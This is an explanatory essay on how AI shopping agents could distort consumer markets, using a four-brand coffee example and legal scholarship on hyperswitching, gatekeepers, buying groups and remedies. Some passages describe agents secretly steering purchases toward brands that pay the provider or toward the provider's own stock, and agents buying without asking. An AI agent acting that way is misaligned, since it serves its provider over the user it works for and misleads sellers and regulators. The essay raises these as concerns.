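| All use such agents, which ask first, and a quarter of those who prefer another brand correct the order | 850 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| No agents, but half of those who prefer another brand buy A out of habit | 700 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| All use agents that pick the preferred brand nine times in ten and otherwise A | 460 | 270 | 180 | 90 |

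Agents that always pick A are an extreme case but not an absurd one, because the most popular brand is the best guess for an agent that knows nothing about a particular household. Agents in the mock shop also often concentrated their purchases on a few products. The 400 households that prefer A are happy, many of the other 600 don't mind it, and the damage appears only in the other three brands' sales.

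If 200 households keep choosing for themselves, those brands sell a fifth of what they would sell if everyone chose. Someone who knew that exactly a fifth of households choose, and that their tastes are typical, could multiply D's 20 sales by five and work out that it would sell 100 if everyone chose. But D would still have the revenue from only 20 sales to pay its staff. A market survey can therefore replace part of what Hayek described, but it can't reward a firm for making a good product.

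Even the information would be less reliable in a small town. Suppose D improves its coffee and 13% of households now prefer it. D's sales rise by 30 packs if every household chooses, but by only six if 200 do, and a rise of six could easily be luck. Luck would matter much less in a country with 40 million households, but a small roaster often has to test new products in a single town.

The effect also depends on who keeps choosing. If the 200 include all 100 households that prefer D, D loses nothing. That might happen if agents disappoint people with unusual tastes. But people who enjoy shopping may keep choosing too, and there is no reason to think they share the taste in coffee of D's customers.

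Check-backs help less than they seem to. When an agent asks "Order brand A for €5?", a household that slightly prefers D may say yes because A is good enough. In the table, three quarters of the households that would rather have another brand accept A anyway. D sells 25 packs, compared with none without check-backs and 100 if everyone bought their favourite. Worse, the agent may record each yes as evidence that the household likes A.

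The agent could restore more of the signal by instead showing the household all four brands with their prices once a year and asking which one it wants. Answering would take about €0.25 worth of someone's time, compared with €3 for twelve monthly confirmations. If everyone answered thoughtfully, sales would return to 400, 300, 200 and 100. However, a brand that improved its coffee in February might have to wait until the next January to gain sales from the improvement.

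### Preferences from last year

Most households will not fill in a form about every product, so agents will infer much of what households want from their earlier purchases. Gal and Elkin-Koren quote three other scholars as saying that algorithms show "a profound deference to precedent". A dog owner who bought one kind of treat last week may want a different kind this week, but the agent has no record of the other treats she might like. If the agent adds its own orders to her purchase history, each order makes it more likely to buy the same treat again.

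This hurts new products most. Suppose 5% of households would prefer a new brand, E, if they tried it. Nobody has bought it yet, so the purchase history contains no evidence for it, and agents that rely on that history never order it. Human shoppers also buy out of habit, but they can discover E by seeing it on the shelf or drinking it at a friend's house.

Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher add a personal drawback in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*. They argue that people form tastes and discover what they want partly by shopping, and that an agent trained on past behaviour may end up "freezing the self". Although a shopper who gave up meat could easily tell her agent, she could not tell it about an interest in Korean food that she would have developed only if she had walked past the right shelf.

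### When everyone's agent changes its mind

If many households use the same model, their purchases can also change too abruptly. Van Loo's *Digital Market Perfection* uses the term "hyperswitching" for the extreme case, in which digital assistants rapidly move millions of customers to whichever seller has the lowest price or the newest product.

In the town where 800 households use agents that pick A, suppose the provider updates its model one night, or B becomes five cents cheaper, and the agents start picking B. A's sales fall from 880 packs to 80, and B's rise from 60 to 860. A has lost 91% of its customers, although nobody's taste in coffee has changed.

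Fast switching helps keep prices down, because A would think hard before raising its price by five cents. But a roaster that could lose nine tenths of its sales overnight has to protect itself, and Van Loo expects costly precautions, such as hoarding cash or joining a conglomerate whose other businesses can absorb the loss. In large markets, he worries that more firms will fail and leave people unemployed. Assistants may also move people's bank accounts, where the danger is greater because a bank that loses its deposits in one night may not be able to pay everyone.

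Van Loo points out that securities regulators can pause the stock market when trading becomes disorderly. A provider could introduce a new model gradually, which would make more sense for coffee than pausing sales. If a tenth of the provider's users got the update each week, A would have ten weeks to cut its price or find out why the new model wasn't choosing its product. According to Van Loo, regulators responsible for the wider economy currently have no jurisdiction over digital assistants, so they could not order a gradual update.

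### Who controls the route to the customer

A provider that chooses coffee for 800 households can sell that choice to brands. If a brand earns €2 a pack, being chosen for 800 packs a month is worth €1,600 a month, or €19,200 a year. Brands will bid to be chosen if the provider lets them. The winner may be the brand with the highest profit margin rather than the best coffee, and it will try to recover its bid by charging more.

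A provider that is itself a seller has a reason to steer purchases even if no other seller pays it. Gal and Elkin-Koren worry about a large platform that controls both agents and suppliers and shapes demand to match its own stock. It could exclude a rival without anyone noticing. For example, if the most efficient roaster sells only 400-gram bags, an agent set to buy 500-gram bags will never buy from it, even though the user doesn't care about the size.

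Scholars disagree about whether a few platforms will end up in this position. Ezrachi and Stucke, two competition lawyers, asked early on whether assistants like Siri and Alexa could limit competition and transfer wealth from users to providers. Gal and Elkin-Koren describe Ezrachi and Stucke's view as pessimistic, with existing platforms inevitably gaining control of buying software. These platforms have important advantages, because their assistants are already on users' phones, also handle calendars and maps, and learn from all of it.

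Gal and Elkin-Koren were more hopeful about the long run. They thought the data an agent needs might come increasingly from cars, fridges and other devices, and that no single firm was likely to control most of the sensors. Nine years later, their hope looks only partly justified. *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), a report by the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission at Germany's economics ministry, finds that the largest digital companies are already building agents into their existing products, which makes it harder for other providers to compete. The report's scientific section, for which Podszun was responsible, warns that agents could become "gatekeepers for consumption". Podszun already held this position, so the warning is not independent support for it.

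Newer companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity now offer agents, which is some evidence against Ezrachi and Stucke's prediction. But access to shops may be the most important barrier, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests.

### Buying together

Agents can also combine their users' orders to get a better price. In the four-brand town, the 800 households with agents might offer to buy A every month if its maker cuts the price from €5 to €4, which would save them €800 a month in total. A household that values D only €0.50 more than A gains €0.50, while one that values D €2 more loses €1. The group gets its discount by promising to buy A regardless of these differences, so the more it saves, the less anyone can learn about its members' tastes from what they buy.

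Shoppers may also welcome grouping because a seller who sees one order for 800 packs can't learn much about any individual buyer, and so can't charge each one what she is willing to pay. Gal and Elkin-Koren call this "anonymization through aggregation". But it could hurt buyers who had been paying less. In their example, a seller charges a law professor more than a student for the same book, and a single price for both could be higher than what the student used to pay.

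Some competition authorities accept that strong buying groups can harm consumers in the long run, because a supplier that must pass most of its gains on to buyers has less reason to invest. Gal and Elkin-Koren note this without testing it. They are more concerned about powerful agents that use their position against other agents, for instance by forbidding a supplier to sell to anyone else at a lower price. A new provider then can't attract users by finding them better deals, so the established one can let its agent get worse without losing them.

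### The skill of shopping

Bartholomew and Becher think shopping teaches habits of comparison, thrift and critical judgement that people also use as citizens. They worry that a society that hands shopping over to software may struggle to rebuild those habits. They do not measure this effect, and it is easy to exaggerate. Few people become better voters by comparing routine products such as dishwasher tablets, and people could spend the time an agent saves them reading a newspaper.

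The loss of skill affects check-backs more directly. Someone who has not bought coffee for ten years doesn't know whether €16 is a good price, or what the alternatives are. She is therefore less likely to catch a mistake, and asking her becomes less useful the longer she has delegated. A household that wanted to keep the skill could do its own shopping now and then, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

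Some buying decisions lose their meaning if software makes them. Bartholomew and Becher mention gifts, which show that the giver has thought about the recipient, and boycotts, in which the decision not to buy is a political act. Clara's mother might be disappointed to learn that an agent chose, ordered and wrapped her birthday present, even if it suited her better than anything Clara would have found.

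### Why agents might make choice count for more

So far we have assumed that households choose well when left alone. The fifth row of the table shows what happens when they don't. If half of those who prefer another brand buy A out of habit, or because it is at eye level, A sells 700 packs although only 400 households like it best, and D sells to only half of the households that prefer it. Agents that know each household's taste and pick its favorite brand nine times in ten bring sales much closer to true preferences than the households' own choices do.

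Gal and Elkin-Koren give several reasons to expect such an improvement. A person who spends two hours looking for a good deal may compare a handful of offers, while software can compare far more in the same time. It can also read the contract terms and offers in foreign languages, and it does not buy on impulse, as a shopper might buy chocolate at the till. Long before today's agents, a program called Farecast predicted changes in air fares with over 70% accuracy, using 50 billion past prices, more than any traveller could have analysed alone.

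Sellers would then have to compete on things buyers currently overlook. If agents check how easy it is to return a vacuum cleaner, shops have a reason to make returns easier, and shoppers without agents benefit too. Because a provider sees many customers' purchases, a shop at a tourist resort would also find it harder to cheat people who will never come back.

The case is particularly strong where sellers profit from making comparison difficult. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* gives the example of "drip pricing", in which a company adds fees late in the checkout, after the customer has spent time on it. An agent can go through every checkout, add up the cleaning fees or baggage charges, and rank the offers by final price. A regulator could ban drip pricing, but companies have plenty of other ways to make people overpay, and an agent that compares final prices works against many of them at once.

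Van Loo writes that in the 1930s, American lawmakers strengthened unions to help workers and imposed stricter duties on the advisers who help investors. Consumers got rules against deceptive sellers, but no comparable helper. On this account, shoppers who chose for themselves never had much power, and agents could finally give them some of the help that workers and investors have had for 90 years.

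An agent could even give sellers more information than they get from purchases. When a household stops buying D, the roaster doesn't know whether the problem was the taste, the price or a box that didn't fit the cupboard. An agent could tell the roaster, with the household's permission. Shahidi and Rusak, who study the economics of AI agents, expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, which would allow new kinds of markets. They also expect new frictions that could offset part of the gain.

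Gal and Elkin-Koren go further and suggest that agents could protect competition. An agent might refuse to buy from a monopolist that sells below cost to drive out a rival, or always buy some of its goods from at least one new seller. This is technically possible, but a household that refuses alone gains little and pays a higher price. Refusing would make sense only if many agents did it together, which would require a kind of coordination that also worries competition lawyers.

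The optimistic case has two weak points. First, the experiments with mock shops found that agents have biases of their own, even though they resist the tricks that work on people. Second, the benefits may not reach the household. According to Gal and Elkin-Koren, a consumer's gain depends on how much better the agent shops than she does, how strong its position is against sellers, and how much of the benefit its provider passes on. If the provider has no serious competitors, it can keep most of a €40 saving that it finds for Clara.

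Still, the optimists are right that the amount of delegation is not the main problem. Every household uses an agent in both the second and the last row of the table, yet D sells nothing in one and 90 packs in the other.

### Limits that protect only the user

Several proposed remedies would do little for D, though they would make agents better for the people who use them. Bartholomew and Becher want every shopping agent to have an "off button" for purchases with personal, cultural or political significance. That would leave gifts and boycotts to people, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. A law could go further and require people to decide certain categories of purchase themselves, but lawmakers would have to choose those categories for everyone. Gal and Elkin-Koren doubt that most people would want software to pick a wedding ring, yet someone who hates shopping might be glad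 of the help. Neither the button nor the law would change much in the market for coffee, because few people attach any such significance to buying it.

A duty of loyalty is more important. Van Loo suggests that the law could impose one on some consumer agents, as it already does on human agents. Such a duty would stop the provider from selling the position of preferred brand for €1,600 a month. But 800 loyal agents could still each choose A as the safest option for a household they have little information about, because their duty is to the user and does not extend to D's survival.

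Gal and Elkin-Koren suggest that providers could show their good intentions by charging a percentage of what they save the customer. That would align the provider's interests with the customer's only on price. A provider that keeps 20% of the savings earns €0.20 if it finds a brand for €4 instead of €5. It has no reason to find out whether Clara would enjoy D more at the same price, because it would earn nothing from doing so.

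Data portability lets users take their preferences and purchase history to another provider. Bartholomew and Becher recommend it, and Van Loo notes that California's 2018 privacy act requires businesses to give consumers their data in machine-readable form. Portability would make it easier to leave a bad agent, which gives providers a reason to act honestly. But if Clara's history consists of 36 packs of A that her old agent bought without asking, the new agent will treat A as her strong preference. The file should at least separate the purchases she chose from those the agent made alone.

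### Limits that reach the market

The natural solution to many households following one model is a variety of agents. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), a position paper, argues for agents that users control. To make them possible, it recommends broad access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

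Variety alone is not enough, though. Suppose the town's households are split evenly and at random among four agents, and each agent always buys the same brand, a different one from the other agents. Every brand sells 250 packs. D survives, but it now sells as much as A even though fewer households prefer it, so the sales figures are as misleading as they were with a single agent. Only 250 households get the coffee they like best, compared with 400 when every agent picked A. Variety helps if people choose agents that suit their tastes, or if the agents learn those tastes in different ways and make different mistakes.

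Agents could also experiment on purpose. If each of the 800 agents that normally pick A tried another brand in one order out of twenty, B, C and D would each sell about 13 extra packs per month, raising D's sales from 20 packs to 33. The agent would have to ask after the purchase whether the household wants the coffee again, because a random order doesn't reveal anything about taste until someone drinks it. This may be the most useful question an agent can ask for the sake of the market. The household should agree to the experiments in advance, and the agent should exclude anything someone might be allergic to.

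The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, is the most developed legal tool for the gatekeeper problem. It restricts platforms from favouring their own services and requires them to open up to others, but only for services on a fixed list. *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* (Goehsl 2026) therefore examines whether AI shopping agents are on that list. The German commission wants the list to cover AI applications. According to the scientific section of its report, the existing category of "virtual assistants" can cover agents. The section also proposes extending the ban on tying services together to agents and clarifying that gatekeepers' agents may not favour their own company's offers.

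These rules would address the platform that steers 800 households to its own brand, but enforcement is too slow to help a roaster that loses its customers overnight. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping search in 2010, decided it in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024 (see the scientific section). The newer law has a target of 12 months, but two cases against Google's parent company had been running for more than 25 months by April 2026.

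Audits could work more quickly. Bartholomew and Becher propose standard labels, similar to nutrition labels, that would show which sources an agent consults, how it weighs them and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Independent auditors would check the labels. Sellers and journalists will read them even though few shoppers will.

Extending the outside price tests suggested earlier to people's tastes would be more informative about the market as a whole. An auditor could take a random 1% of a provider's users, show them the available brands and prices, ask which they would buy, and compare their answers with what their agents had been buying. If 10% of users want brand D and the agents buy it for 2%, the agents are distorting the market even if nobody overpays. The test would catch mistakes as well as deliberate steering, without requiring anyone to understand how the model works.

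Bartholomew and Becher would make any such law expire after a set period unless legislators renew it. This makes sense for rules about products that change every few months, but each renewal also gives providers a chance to lobby against the rules.

### Is there a safe share?

A limit on delegation could be numerical, such as a rule that software may make no more than half of a market's purchases. Neither Gal and Elkin-Koren's analysis of market effects nor Bartholomew and Becher's article proposes such a limit. Competition law uses numbers for related problems. In their 1996 guidance on health care, American antitrust agencies assumed that a joint buying group was good for competition if it accounted for less than 35% of a product's sales. Gal and Elkin-Koren saw no reason to exempt groups of agents from that rule. The Digital Markets Act's thresholds for gatekeepers are 10,000 business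 users and 45 million end users, about a tenth of the EU's population.

Both numbers measure the size of one buyer or one platform, so they don't show how many people must choose for themselves. A town in which 30 providers each serve 3% of households would pass both tests easily, even if all 30 used the same underlying model and bought only A.

The four-brand example shows why a general number would be hard to defend. If a share s of N households choose for themselves, a brand that a share p of households prefer, and that agents buy for a share a of their users, sells

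N × (s × p + (1 − s) × a)

packs. Suppose each brand needs to sell 50 packs a month in the town to stay in business. If agents never buy D, at least 50% of households must choose for themselves to keep it alive. For C the minimum is 25%, and for B about 17%. The new brand E, which only 5% of households would prefer, can't survive unless everyone chooses. Any single limit would be too strict for some products and useless for others.

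If the agents buy D for just 5% of their users, half of its true share, D sells at least 50 packs no matter how many households delegate. This small improvement in the agents helps D as much as persuading half the town to choose its own coffee again. It would also be much easier to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a provider's orders but could not easily require people to do their own shopping.

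A threshold might still be useful for deciding when to investigate. If agents using one underlying model made, say, a third of the purchases in a market, a competition authority could look more closely and ask the provider for audit results. The exact threshold would be chosen for convenience, like the 35% figure for buying groups. It should probably be lower for markets with many small or new brands, and for services such as bank accounts, where everyone's agents moving suddenly could do harm within a day.
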